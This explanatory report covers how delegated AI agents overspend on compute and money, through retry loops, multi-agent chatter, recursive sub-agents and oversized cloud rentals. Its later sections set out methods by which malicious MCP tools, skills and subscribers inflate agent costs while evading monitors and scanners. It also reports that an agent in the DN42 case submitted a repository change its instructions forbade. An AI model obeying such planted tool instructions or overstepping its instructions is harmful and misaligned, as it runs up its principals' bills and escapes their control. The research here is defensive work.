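# Resource exhaustion by delegated AI agents and the contract terms that cap its cost

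## What a delegated agent consumes and who pays

Resource exhaustion by delegated AI agents is the overuse of computing, time or money by an AI agent working on someone else's task, usually at that party's expense. The delegator is the person, firm or program that hands over the task. The delegatee is the agent that takes it on, together with whoever runs the agent and receives payment for it. Economists and lawyers call the delegator the principal and have written at length about principals who pay for work they cannot watch. AI agents add to this problem because they can keep spending for days without anyone approving the charges. An overrun is consumption beyond what the delegator budgeted or would have agreed to. Delegators limit their losses with budgets, software-enforced caps, and contract terms such as fixed prices, escrow (money that a third party or a program holds until agreed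 conditions are met) and bonds (deposits that a delegatee forfeits if it breaks the agreement).

### The agent loop

The AI agents in this report are large language models connected to software that acts on their replies. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, follows. The software sends the model a prompt containing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software, such as a search, a database query or a payment. The software carries out the call, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when a reply contains no tool call.

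Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives an example in the documentation for its agent-building kit. A user asks the agent to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It then reads two files, edits one of them, reruns the tests, which now pass, and reports that the work is done. This takes four model calls and five tool calls. Restructuring a whole module can take dozens of tool calls, and without a limit the agent keeps running until the model stops making tool calls. The delegator does not choose the number of steps, and nobody knows it beforehand.

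Models read and write text in tokens, chunks of about four characters of English, and providers bill by the token. The context is the text sent to the model at each step. Its maximum size, the context window, is one million tokens on Anthropic's recent models. A model keeps no memory between calls, so the software resends the full history with every request, as Anthropic explains for its coding agent Claude Code.

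### Computing, time and money

Tokens account for most of the computing charges on a delegator's bill, but there are other fees. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists $10 per thousand web searches, $0.05 an hour for containers that run code, beyond a free monthly allowance, and $0.08 for each hour that a hosted agent session is running. A search costs more than its one-cent fee because the results enter the context and count as input tokens again at later steps. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour coding session costs about 70 cents, with eight cents for running time and the rest for tokens.

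Elapsed time is a separate resource. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest generally available model, reports that the model can work on an engineering problem for days and coordinate more than a thousand sub-agents, the agents to which a delegatee passes parts of its task. Three days of session time would cost under six dollars at the hourly rate above, but the delegator may lose more from the delay if the result is useless and a deadline has passed. A deadline also does little to limit the bill, because a thousand sub-agents working in parallel can do a thousand hours of agent work in one hour.

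A delegated agent spends money on model fees and cloud services, which rise with usage, and on purchases, which don't necessarily. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a framework for handing tasks to agents, counts token usage, fees for outside software and energy among the costs of a task. An agent with a payment card or permission to rent servers can commit far more money than these costs in a single tool call, and tracking token usage would give no warning of it.

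### Whose account

Most of these charges come through metered billing, in which the provider charges for the amount used, usually afterwards. Which account is charged depends on how the delegator obtained the agent.

A delegator that runs the agent itself supplies its own API keys, which identify the account to charge. The provider then charges the delegator for every token and search, including those that sub-agents use. The invoice may come from the model's developer or from a cloud company. Amazon and Google, for instance, invoice customers who use Claude through their platforms. The delegator gets no refund if the agent fails. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main complaints about the pricing of coding agents: users pay for failed tasks, and they learn the cost only when the task is over.

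With a hosted service, the operator holds the account with the model provider, and the customer pays a subscription or a usage fee. The operator bears the cost of heavy use up to the plan's allowance. Beyond that, the customer may pay more. For example, a Claude Code subscriber who uses credits after reaching the plan's limit pays for that extra use. Bai and colleagues argue that flat subscriptions suit chat products because a typical chat user consumes a predictable and bounded amount, an assumption that doesn't hold for agent tasks. A firm that puts an agent on its public website is more exposed, because strangers set the tasks and the firm pays the provider.

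Tomašev and colleagues imagine markets in which delegators advertise tasks and outside agents bid for them. The winning agent pays its own supplier for model calls and recovers the cost through its price, so the price terms determine which party bears an overrun. If agent A hires B, and B hires C, then A has no contract with C and may be unable to observe C's work. In the paper's scheme, B sends A a signed report on C with a line such as "resources consumed: 5 GPU-hours" (hours of work by a graphics processor), so A relies on B's figure for a cost that A may end up paying.

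### The cost of sending the history again

The loop has an arithmetical consequence that surprises many people who pay for it. Let the starting prompt have *s* tokens, and let each step add *d* tokens of model output and tool results. Step 1 sends *s* tokens, step 2 sends *s* + *d*, and step *k* sends *s* + (*k* − 1)*d*. Over *n* steps the billed input is the sum of these:

*ns* + *dn*(*n* − 1)/2

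The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second grows with the square of that number. If *s* = 5,000 and *d* = 2,000, a ten-step run uses 50,000 + 90,000 = 140,000 billed tokens. A hundred-step run uses 500,000 + 9,900,000 = 10.4 million, about 74 times as many.

Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists current rates for Claude Fable 5.2 of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Input costs $1.12 for the short run and $83.20 for the long one. If the model writes 500 of the 2,000 tokens at each step, output adds only 20 cents to the short run and $2 to the long one.

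Few agents run at the full input rate, because providers offer caching. The provider stores its processing of the prompt, and if the next request begins with exactly the same text, the provider charges a lower rate for that part. For Fable 5.2, a cache read costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal rate, and writing new text to the cache costs $10 per million. If the cache is intact at every step, the hundred-step run writes 203,000 tokens for $2.03 and reads 10.2 million for $2.04.

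| | 10 steps | 100 steps | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 140,000 | 10,400,000 | 74 |
| Cost without caching | $1.12 | $83.20 | 74 |
| Cost when every step finds the cache | $0.25 | $4.07 | 16 |
| Cost when every step misses and rewrites it | $1.40 | $104.00 | 74 |

Caching therefore reduces the squared term but doesn't remove it. Bolin points out that cache hits make the model's computation grow linearly with the length of a run, but the provider still charges for each stored token every time a request reads it. From about step 50 in the example, rereading old text costs more per step than adding new text. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model whose cache reads cost a tenth of its input rate, this happens from about step 12. That is consistent with Bai and colleagues' cost breakdown for that model on 500 software problems, where cache reads were the largest item in every phase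 of the work, in both dollars and tokens.

The discount is also easy to lose. Anthropic's cache lasts five minutes by default, counted from the start of the last request that used it. If a slow test suite delays the agent for longer than that just before step 100, the step costs $2.03 instead of about six cents. Changing the model or the list of tools mid-run can also cause a cache miss, and an early bug in Codex caused misses by listing the tools in an inconsistent order. Some agents lose most of the discount by design. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of how agents load the servers that run models, found that reuse of stored text fell to 1% or lower in applications that rearrange or refetch their context at each turn, as research agents often do.

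Shortening the history reduces the squared term. One way to do this is compaction, in which the software replaces old messages with a summary. If it does so every 20 steps in the example and each summary takes 3,000 tokens, the hundred steps bill about 2.8 million input tokens, including the requests that produce the summaries, or $23 without caching. As long as the interval between summaries stays fixed, cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps. But compaction breaks the cache for the conversation, and where caching works well there is little left to save, since all the rereading in the hundred-step run came to $2.04. Anthropic also warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may not survive, which could include an instruction about how much to spend. Its kit compacts automatically only when the context nears the window's limit of a million tokens, so the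 hundred-step run, which ends at 203,000, would not normally trigger it.

Recorded use suggests that the hundred-step example, in which the average call carries 104,000 tokens, is realistic. *TokTier* (2026) analysed more than 150,000 calls by coding agents and found a median context of 86,000 tokens for Codex and 123,000 for Claude Code, with little new text in most calls. *Green SARC* (2026) derives the same squared growth, which it calls "State Snowball", but billed tokens did not grow that way when it replayed 8,902 ordinary chat conversations. The paper attributes the growth to software that resends everything, and treats it as an avoidable design fault.

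The same mistake therefore costs more in a run with many steps or a long starting prompt. One extra step adds *s* + *nd* tokens to the bill. Without caching, that is 25,000 tokens, or 20 cents, in the ten-step run and 205,000 tokens, or $1.64, in the hundred-step run. The extra step adds the same amount whether it comes early or late, because every later request sends an early step's text again. *TokenCast* (2026), which forecasts token use during a run, describes a run in which an agent answered a question about a long document in its first call but failed to save the answer because the file already existed. Repairing and checking the file took five more calls of about 130,000 input tokens each. The run consumed 787,000 tokens, most of them after the agent had its answer.

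### When consumption becomes exhaustion

Tomašev and colleagues use "resource exhaustion" only for deliberate attacks by a delegatee, the person or agent that takes on the work. They list it among the threats from malicious delegatees, which accept work in order to do harm. Such a delegatee mounts a denial-of-service attack (one that makes a system unusable by overloading it) by "intentionally consuming excessive computational or physical resources, or overwhelming shared APIs".

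Much overspending meets neither condition. The agent in the *TokenCast* case had no such intent. The DeepMind paper treats such cases separately, as an ordinary reason for a delegator to revise its plans, and predicts in a footnote that they will be frequent because precise budgets are hard to set in complex environments. Its entry on "agent traps" covers outsiders who plant hostile instructions in material that an agent reads, but it discusses the hijacking of the agent and doesn't mention the bill. Even a dishonest delegatee may fall outside the definition, because one that pads its work to earn a larger fee may well prefer its client to stay solvent and hire it again.

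The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that lists the ten main security risks in applications built on language models, uses the broader term "unbounded consumption". Its *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* attributes the problem to applications that let users run "excessive and uncontrolled inferences" (an inference is one run of the model). It lists outages, financial loss, degraded service and theft of the model as consequences. One of its examples is denial of wallet, in which an attacker starts a great many operations on a service that pays for each one, harming the victim through the bill rather than an outage.

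OWASP's entry is the better starting point for anyone who has to pay, because the flaw it describes is a missing limit, which can be shown without proving intent. However, it is written from the service provider's perspective, with the provider as the victim and users as the source of the load. In delegation, the load often comes from an agent that holds the payer's own credentials and is doing roughly what the payer asked.

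Overruns can be sorted by cause into accident, provocation and gain to the delegatee. In an accident, nobody wants the extra consumption. The agent takes more steps because it repeats one that keeps failing or searches for something that does not exist. Under provocation, an outsider causes the overrun, for example by feeding the agent long pages that make every later step consume more, or tasks that never quite finish. A delegatee may gain by earning more from a longer run or by wasting the delegator's resources to save itself effort. This third group includes the saboteur described by Tomašev and colleagues, which counts the delegator's loss as its gain. All three causes can produce the same invoice. Tomašev and colleagues say that work passed between agents is at present too opaque to tell incompetence from malice, so a delegator may have to limit the loss before it knows the cause.

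## How agents overspend by accident

The agent loop ends when the model returns a reply without a tool call. An agent therefore overspends by accident only if no rule outside the model stops it and either something keeps prompting another step or a single step is very expensive. The model chooses each step from its context, which normally contains the task and the results so far but not the running cost. Unless the software adds that cost, the context doesn't show whether a step cost three dollars or one cent.

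### Retrying an error that will not go away

Programmers routinely write software that retries after an error, because many errors disappear on a second attempt, for example when a server was briefly overloaded or the model left out a bracket. If the cause is permanent, such as a damaged record or a tool that cannot handle a certain format, every attempt fails. The agent keeps trying because its context still shows an unfinished task. The model may also vary its attempts slightly, so that each failure looks like a new problem. The software lacks a cap on attempts, after which it would hand the problem to a person.

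*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports loops with no limit on retries, found by searching the code of published agent projects. One project, LiteRAG, asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can parse the reply. It discards the parser's errors, and it also starts again whenever it rejects a plan. Another, a sample assistant from Nvidia, responds to an empty reply by adding the message "Respond with a real output." to the history and querying the model again, so each retry lengthens the history.

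A time limit can end a loop that has no cap on attempts, though how much money it saves depends on how fast the agent spends. *What happens when an AI agent gets stuck in an infinite loop*, a post on the investor Tom Tunguz's website, describes an agent that tried to change three files at once and kept going until a 600-second timeout ended the run. A second loop began when the software failed to fill in a prompt template, and the agent kept making tool calls without making progress.

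Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes an accounting agent at a financial-services company that entered a loop without any attacker being involved. It made more than 15,000 high-cost API calls (paid requests to other software) in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. The article summarises *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy.

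In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) reports that the company had assigned the agent to reconcile anomalies in its ledger and given it direct read and write access to internal billing databases. The overspending began when the agent came across a corrupted null, the marker that a database uses for a missing value. The tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record, with the company charged for every attempt. Churchill attributes these details to Mandiant's report, whereas Help Net Security gives the bill but doesn't mention the null. Both accounts rely on Mandiant, and since the company is anonymous, outsiders cannot check the figures.

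The totals imply an average of about $3.30 per call and more than four calls per second. At Claude Fable 5.2's input rate of $8 per million tokens, $3.30 would pay for a context of over 400,000 tokens. A loop that waits for each reply from a large model could not make four calls per second, so the agent must have made many calls in parallel or sent many of them to a faster paid service. Even a ten-minute timeout would have allowed more than $8,000 of spending. Churchill recommends a ceiling that the software checks before each paid action, and imagines one that stops the agent at call 200. At the average price, that would have limited the loss to about $670. The ceiling would have protected the transactions less, because the agent could write to live databases from its first attempt.

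### Agents that keep answering each other

When two agents exchange messages, each message becomes the other agent's input, and a language model will reply to almost any input. A reviewing agent can nearly always suggest another improvement, which a writing agent can nearly always make. The exchange can continue without an error in either agent's context, because each agent sees a new and reasonable request from a colleague.

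Frameworks, the code libraries developers use to build agents, offer two common ways to end such a conversation. Developers can set a maximum number of turns or write a test that recognises a closing message. The test works only if one of the models produces that message in the expected form, so a conversation without a turn limit depends on the models to end it. Hou and colleagues found 14 such conversations in 13 projects.

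The best-known example is a loop that reportedly ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, traces the story to a post on Medium, a site where anyone can publish, which the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. According to this account, four agents assigned to research, analysis, verification and summary exchanged messages while the monitoring dashboard showed nothing wrong, and the team learned of the problem from its monthly invoice. The story remains unconfirmed because all the retellings rest on the Medium post, even though Anhaia writes that the number is real and newsletters such as *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* also treat the loop as fact.

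The $47,000 bill is at least possible. Spread over eleven days, it comes to about $178 an hour, which would buy 22 million input tokens at $8 per million. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight*, by a developer who writes as nerudek_vibecoder, describes another system of four agents that consumed about 27 million input tokens an hour for some 15 hours in May 2026. Reaching the same bill would have taken more tokens with cheaper models, and more still with caching.

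### Sub-agents that start more sub-agents

An agent starts a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call. If sub-agents may do the same, the number of agents can multiply at each level. Suppose each agent starts *b* others and delegation goes *D* levels deep. The total, including the first agent, is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*D*

If each agent starts five sub-agents, three levels of delegation produce 156 agents, including the first. The first agent's context contains reports from its own five sub-agents but not the work of the 150 agents below them. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high* relays a similar warning from Forcepoint, a data security company, that one simple request can set off tens or hundreds of operations. People may overlook the growth too. A Forcepoint researcher points out that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents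 work.

A step limit on each agent does little to control the total, since 156 agents with 50 steps each can still take 7,800 steps. The delegator needs a limit on delegation depth or on the number of agents, and a shared budget for all of them. The same problem occurs when an agent calls one sub-agent repeatedly. A turn limit inside the sub-agent ends each call but doesn't stop the outer agent from making another.

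Even a shared budget can fail if several sub-agents check it at once. Suppose $10 remains and five sub-agents look at the balance before any of them has recorded its spending. Each finds $10 and starts a job that costs $8, and together they spend $40. This fault is called a race condition. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), a study of cost problems in agent software, attributes 11 of its 110 records to delegation and describes this fault as their typical form. It also proposes a budget type for the Rust programming language that prevents the fault.

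### Processing the same data again

Every agent rereads its history, as the cost formula in the first section assumes. An agent can overspend by accident when that history, or a single item in it, grows much larger than anyone expected, or when the software processes it again for no benefit. No step fails, each request looks normal, and the agent may even be making progress.

The four-agent system from May 2026 used 262 million input tokens in one day, compared with about 100 million on a normal heavy day. It used another 134 million overnight. *400 Million Tokens Burned Overnight* reports totals of about 400 million input tokens and 3 million output tokens over 5,080 requests. That is roughly 79,000 tokens read and 600 written per request, which suggests that the agents were mostly rereading old text. At Fable 5.2's rates, 400 million input tokens would cost $3,200 without caching and $80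 if every token came from the cache.

Khan records several other ways this happens. Two of the records concern Claude Code, which got stuck in compaction, the step meant to shorten the history. One user spent $235 in four days. In another project, the software inserted a single image as text, which overflowed the context 31-fold. In Mastra, a framework for building agents, a component that observes the agent's work sent up to two million tokens in one model call.

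Automatically shortening long inputs could reduce overspending, but a maintainer of the smolagents framework told users that the project had decided against truncating steps because doing so "would introduce silent errors". If the software removes text that the agent needs, the agent may give a wrong answer without any sign that something is missing. A limit on context size or total tokens that ends the run with an error message avoids this problem, although the delegator still pays for the unfinished work.

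### Renting more machinery than the job needs

An agent with access to a cloud account can overspend without repeating anything. In May 2026 an agent tried to scan DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise the routing methods of the internet. Lan Tian (2026), a member of that community, gives the fullest account in *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*. On 9 May a user named JertLinc3522 posted a request on the site where DN42's volunteers manage the network's files. *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post summarising the events, explains that the agent was asking the volunteers to register a network for it because its instructions forbade it to write code in repositories. Later that day the agent submitted a change to the repository anyway.

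The agent proposed to scan DN42's whole IPv6 address block every hour at a combined 100 gigabits per second "to create an index of the network". It started five large m8g.12xlarge servers on Amazon Web Services (AWS). The operator shut the agent down within 24 hours. The bill came to $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894, according to the operator.

The money was wasted because the agent never connected to the network it was meant to scan. Lan Tian reports that the agent's registration was correct but its network never appeared in DN42's global routing table. Members also pointed out in their chat that anyone could already download records of DN42's routes for free. If the agent meant to probe every address, adding servers would not have made the scan feasible. The block has 2^120 addresses, so even at 150 million probes per second, about the most that 100 gigabits per second can carry,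 one pass would take some 3 × 10^20 years.

This overrun began with a goal, "an index of the network", that had no stated size. It could mean a list of routes that fits on a laptop or a record of every address, and the agent planned for something near the second. Starting a server also succeeds on the first attempt, so the agent's history contained no failures to suggest a mistake. In *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, an article for the software news site InfoQ, Wiggers calls the servers oversized and reports that cloud billing runs about a day behind an agent's spending. The incident lasted as long as that delay.

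The relevant limit is on the size and hourly price of what an agent may rent without a person's approval. A cap on steps would not have prevented the loss, because an agent can rent five servers in a few tool calls and the charges continue while the agent is idle.

### A catalogue of 63 overruns

These cases show how overruns happen but not whether they recur across different software. Khan's study addresses that question with fault reports from GitHub, where many programmers publish code and discuss its faults. Khan selected 21 projects with at least 1,000 stars (a measure of popularity) that either offered a budget setting or had a fault report whose title mentioned runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' fault reports for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", found 167 candidates, and kept the 110 that gave a dollar loss or token count, described a specific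 mechanism, or showed a maintainer acknowledging the problem.

Khan classes 63 of the 110 records as confirmed incidents, in which a user reported an overrun that others could reproduce. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledged that a budget feature was absent or broken. Fourteen are requests for such a feature, and five are borderline. A second person independently labelled the records as fixed bugs, unfixed bugs, feature requests or maintainers' statements. The two sets of labels agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement, and the measure corrects for chance). The count of 63 comes from a different grouping that Khan made afterwards, so the kappa doesn't directly support it. Khan also advises caution about the count, since a complaint about a missing feature could be classed as either an incident or a request.

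One user reported the largest loss, about $2,150, which makes up most of the catalogue's total. This loss is less than a twentieth of the bill in Mandiant's case. The difference may come from where Khan looked, because companies seldom describe large losses on a public issue tracker. Khan lists internal records and closed-source products among the catalogue's omissions.

Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 records. The next largest are software that failed to show costs properly (22) and contexts that grew too large (13). These counts include the feature requests and acknowledged gaps as well as the 63 incidents. The ranking is rough because the second rater agreed only moderately with Khan about which mechanism was responsible (a kappa of 0.44).

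Khan warns repeatedly that the catalogue does not estimate how often agents overspend. It includes only projects and reports that mention cost problems, and Khan did not count the runs that went well. A follow-up partly corrects for this by examining 20 popular agent projects chosen without regard to cost problems. It found similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person classified the reports. That figure counts projects with at least one such report, which could have come from thousands of runs or millions. The yearly count rose from 18 records in 2023 to 52 in 2025, but the number of agent projects also grew.

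Maintainers often fixed the faults quickly, sometimes on the day of the report, but by then at least one user had already paid. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before it cost a user money. Such cases would rarely appear in the catalogue, however, because a user whose software stopped an overrun in time has little reason to report a fault.

### Searching code for loops without limits

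Hou and colleagues built IAL-Scan, a tool that reads a project's Python code without running it, to look for faults before they cost anyone money. It searches for what they call "infinite agentic loops" (IALs), cycles that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or other agents without an effective stopping rule.

IAL-Scan first lists the parts of the program involved in repetition: the conditions that decide whether to continue, the calls that cost money, the places where the history grows, and the limits. Much of an agent's repetition comes from the framework, which carries out tool calls and passes control between agents, so it does not appear as a loop in the developer's own code. IAL-Scan therefore includes models of eight frameworks and adds the connections they create. It joins all of this into a graph and looks for cycles, which are paths that lead back to where they began. A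 cycle becomes a candidate if no fixed limit covers all of it and it can reach a paid call or enlarge the history. A language model, GPT-5.5, then removes candidates that appear harmless, and two of the researchers review the rest.

An exit condition that depends on the model's reply doesn't count as a limit on a loop. The paper gives the example of Bisheng, an open-source project whose code keeps sending the history back to the model for as long as the model asks for tools. Each web search adds text to that history. The code's instruction to leave a loop ends only the inner loop, which goes through the tool calls in one reply, and not the outer loop that calls the model again.

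The researchers applied IAL-Scan to 6,549 agent projects with 33 million lines of code. The first stage found 340 candidates in 264 projects, and the language model reduced them to 74 alerts. The reviewers confirmed that 68 of these alerts, in 47 projects, were failures.

| Type of loop without an effective limit | Failures | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 | 10 |
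| Repeated tool calls | 16 | 11 |
| Conversations between agents | 14 | 13 |
| Workflow cycles | 9 | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the cycle | 7 | 2 |
| Delegation, evaluation and repeated agent runs | 5 | 4 |

Retries are the largest group both here and in Khan's catalogue, at about a quarter of each. The frameworks already offer limits on turns or iterations, but the developers had left them out, disabled them or applied them to the wrong part of the cycle. In the six false alarms, IAL-Scan had failed to recognise a working limit. One of these limits was a framework's default of three iterations.

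Of IAL-Scan's 74 alerts, 68 were confirmed failures, which gives the paper's precision of 91.9%. A developer who receives an alert therefore has good reason to look at the code. The exact rate varies between runs because it depends on the language model's judgement. Two repetitions on the same candidates produced 73 and 70 alerts, which included 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures, or about 88% and 86% precision.

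IAL-Scan can miss loops, and its precision does not measure how many. The researchers checked 239 places that two other AI-based methods had flagged and IAL-Scan had not, and found seven more failures. But they ran those methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had found a candidate, and did not search the other 6,285 for missed loops. The 47 projects found to be affected are 0.7% of the total, though the true share could be considerably higher.

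The rate also doesn't measure how often these loops run away or what they cost, because the reviewers confirmed each failure by reading code, not by observing a run or a bill. If the model nearly always returns a usable reply, a loop without a limit may rarely run past one or two steps. The search excluded agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code, such as looking for something that doesn't exist. It also treated any loop with a fixed limit as safe, even if the limit was high. A loop limited to 100 steps would pass this test, although the 100-step run in the first section cost $83.

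## How outsiders drive up an agent's costs

The loops that IAL-Scan searches for are accidental, but an outsider can also cause a runaway loop on purpose, without the victim's password or access to the victim's computers. Other people write much of the text in an agent's context: web pages, documents, error messages, replies from outside tools, and skills. Skills are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to teach an agent a task. Whoever writes this text can influence how many steps the agent takes and how much each step costs. An attacker can therefore cause a denial of wallet, in which the victim's own agent runs up the bill.

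Most of the research concerns the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic developed for connecting agents to tools. An MCP server sends the agent a description of each tool and, later, the tool's replies, all of which enter the agent's context. Attackers can use this access to lengthen the chain of tool calls, return bulky text that the provider bills again at every later step, provoke retries, or give the agent unrelated work.

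Researchers usually report an amplification factor, which is the resources used under attack divided by the resources used for the same task without the attack. Published factors range from about 1.2 to 14,293, but the largest uses a different denominator.

### Why a limit on reply length is not enough

Early attacks targeted a single model call. *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports that it cost less than a dollar to add a poisoned example to the data for fine-tuning (further training) OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model then repeated itself until it reached the maximum length of 16,000 tokens, compared with about 500 before. If a reply may contain at most *M* tokens, no attack of this kind can make one call produce more than *M* tokens of output.

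The limit of *M* tokens applies to each call separately, so an agent that makes *n* calls can produce up to *nM* tokens of output. The input can grow faster, because each reply joins the history that the software resends with later calls. If every reply has the maximum length, the software resends *Mn*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens of old replies, by the same arithmetic as in the first section. With *M* = 16,384 and seven calls, that is about 115,000 tokens of output and 344,000 tokens of repeated input. A lower limit reduces both amounts, but it also cuts off long replies that the user wants, and the attacker can offset the reduction by triggering more calls.

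Some attacks on agents are easy to notice because they make the agent fail its task. *Breaking Agents* misled agents into repetitive or irrelevant actions, causing failure rates above 80% in several settings. *OTora*, by contrast, increased the number of reasoning tokens used by shopping, email and operating-system agents up to tenfold, while their accuracy stayed close to normal.

### Longer chains of tool calls

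In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned benign MCP servers into malicious ones. The altered server keeps the tool's name and function but presents the tool as a procedure with several stages. At each stage, the agent has to call the tool again and supply a long piece of filler text. If the agent shortens the text, the server requests a correction. After the last stage, the server returns the usual, correct result. An automated search tries small changes of wording until agents reliably follow the procedure.

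The researchers tested six models on 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two benchmarks of tool use. The models wrote an average of between 87 and 1,298 tokens per query with benign servers, and between 57,000 and 90,000 with malicious ones. In 76% to 96% of the attacked runs, depending on the model and benchmark, the agent followed the long procedure and completed the user's task. Agents completed 84% to 100% of the tasks with benign servers.

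The factor of 658 is the increase in Mistral Large's output tokens per query on BFCL, from 87 to 57,255. The paper's abstract calls this "per-query cost", but the figure excludes input tokens and does not measure money spent. The factor is large partly because Mistral Large normally produces few tokens on these tasks. ByteDance's Seed-32B produced more under attack, 90,298 tokens, but its factor is only 95 because it normally produces 950.

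The total bill would grow much less. Suppose the starting prompt has 5,000 tokens and the model is Claude Fable 5.2 without caching. A run without an attack that makes two model calls costs about eight cents, nearly all of it for input. If the attacked run makes six tool calls and then answers, its 57,255 output tokens cost $2.29 and its roughly 235,000 input tokens cost $1.88. The bill rises about 50-fold, to $4.17.

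Zhou and colleagues ran the models on their own hardware, where the attack also raised energy use by a factor of roughly 100 to 560. It slowed a harmless task running on the same machine to about half its normal speed.

A check on the final answer misses this attack because the answer is correct, so the researchers also tested defences that examine the run. One filter rejects text that is unusually hard for a language model to predict. The attack's text scored 11 to 15 on this measure, far below the thresholds of 39 to 94 that the researchers derived from honest tool descriptions. Two safety models that read the whole run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, and the agent also flagged fewer than 3% when prompted to watch for suspicious behaviour. Safety models are meant to detect harmful content, and filler text is harmless apart from its cost. Caps on the tokens or tool calls in a session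 did limit the cost, but the attack tended to use up the full allowance.

These experiments ran in a simulator with stand-in tool results and one tool per task. *Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attack in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with many tools and skills. The malicious skill requires a staged "verification" with long lists of numbers before it releases the data the user asked for. The table compares an ordinary request with the most demanding version of the attack.

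| Model | Input tokens, ordinary request | Input tokens under attack | Factor | Cost before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 | 218,697 | 16.4 | $0.019 → $0.286 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 | 154,844 | 2.9 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (wrong result) | 60,593 | 310,394 | 5.1 | $0.187 → $1.011 |

These factors are far below 658, partly because OpenClaw sends a long prompt with every call, including instructions for every enabled skill, so even an ordinary request uses many tokens. The models could also avoid writing out the lists. Gemini first wrote the numbers itself, then switched to a script to generate them, and its output never exceeded 1,273 tokens. Most of the extra consumption came from resending the history.

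The dollar figures are upper bounds because they ignore discounts for cached text, which made up most of the input. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal rate, Claude's input bill rises about threefold instead of fivefold.

Whether the user notices depends on the interface. A chat window may show the repeated calls, while a terminal may replace them with short progress messages. In a scheduled run, the calls may go unseen until someone reads the logs. In one successful run with Gemini, the skill added nine model calls and 56 seconds.

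In *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is a customer of a firm that sells agent-run software by subscription, and the firm pays for the model. Unlike the other attackers, the customer controls both the prompt and a tool. The tool accurately reports whether a background process, such as synchronising a staff directory, has finished. The customer assigns an ordinary task and asks the agent to confirm that the process is complete before stopping. The process stays unfinished while new updates keep arriving, so the agent keeps checking long after it has done the task.

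The model Qwen3.8-27B made 200 tool calls instead of five on a task that involved creating a channel and posting a message, and it stopped only at the limit for the run. Control experiments with a lower limit of 40 turns showed that the tool, the new prompt and the incoming updates have to work together. With the tool but the original prompt, the agent made four calls and never used the tool. With the tool and the new prompt but no updates, it made five calls. When updates kept arriving as well, it made 40.

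The paper's highest factor, 93.88, is for requests to the simulated apps in the AppWorld benchmark, where Claude Sonnet 5 made about 2,700 requests instead of 29. Yu and colleagues report a median factor of 8.7 for tokens across matched runs. When a run reaches its limit, the factor depends on the limit as much as on the attack. For example, 200 calls instead of five is a factor of 40 because the researchers allowed 200.

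All the attacked runs passed the benchmarks' own checks, which test whether the channel exists but do not test synchronisation. Five industrial scanners flagged none of 22 OverServe tools, and the most sensitive of four research detectors flagged six. A scanner that inspects one tool at a time has little to detect, because the tool does what its description says it does. But the researchers selected the tasks and simulated the updates, so the results do not show how often a customer could do this to a real service.

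### Bulky text that stays in the context

A tool can also raise the bill by returning too much text. If step 3 of a 50-step run adds 1,000 unnecessary tokens to the history, the provider bills for them 47 more times, because the agent resends the history at every step. In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) combined this padding with a plausible reason to continue, such as partial search results and another page to fetch. The agent then takes more steps and resends a longer history each time.

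The researchers ran 243 sessions, some of them without an attack, on six model families and tried six variants of the attack. Their highest factor was 14,293, where the factor is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call. A session can also have a high factor without an attack. The hundred-step run in the first section has a factor of 2,080 because it sends 10.4 million tokens after a first call of 5,000. The researchers also opened each attacked session with a request of only two to ten tokens, which helped keep the divisor small.

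They compare the dollar costs of attacked and honest sessions. The 69 attacked sessions with a list price cost 82 cents on average and $3.40 at most. Nine honest sessions averaged 1.4 cents, and none cost more than 2.5 cents. The attacked sessions cost about 59 times as much on average, though nine sessions are a small baseline.

Gradual attacks sometimes cost more than direct ones. On Llama-3.3-70B, every session under the most direct variant ended within two turns, and total input averaged 23 times that of the first call. A variant that began with small replies and enlarged them later kept the agent working longer, and total input averaged 386 times that of the first call.

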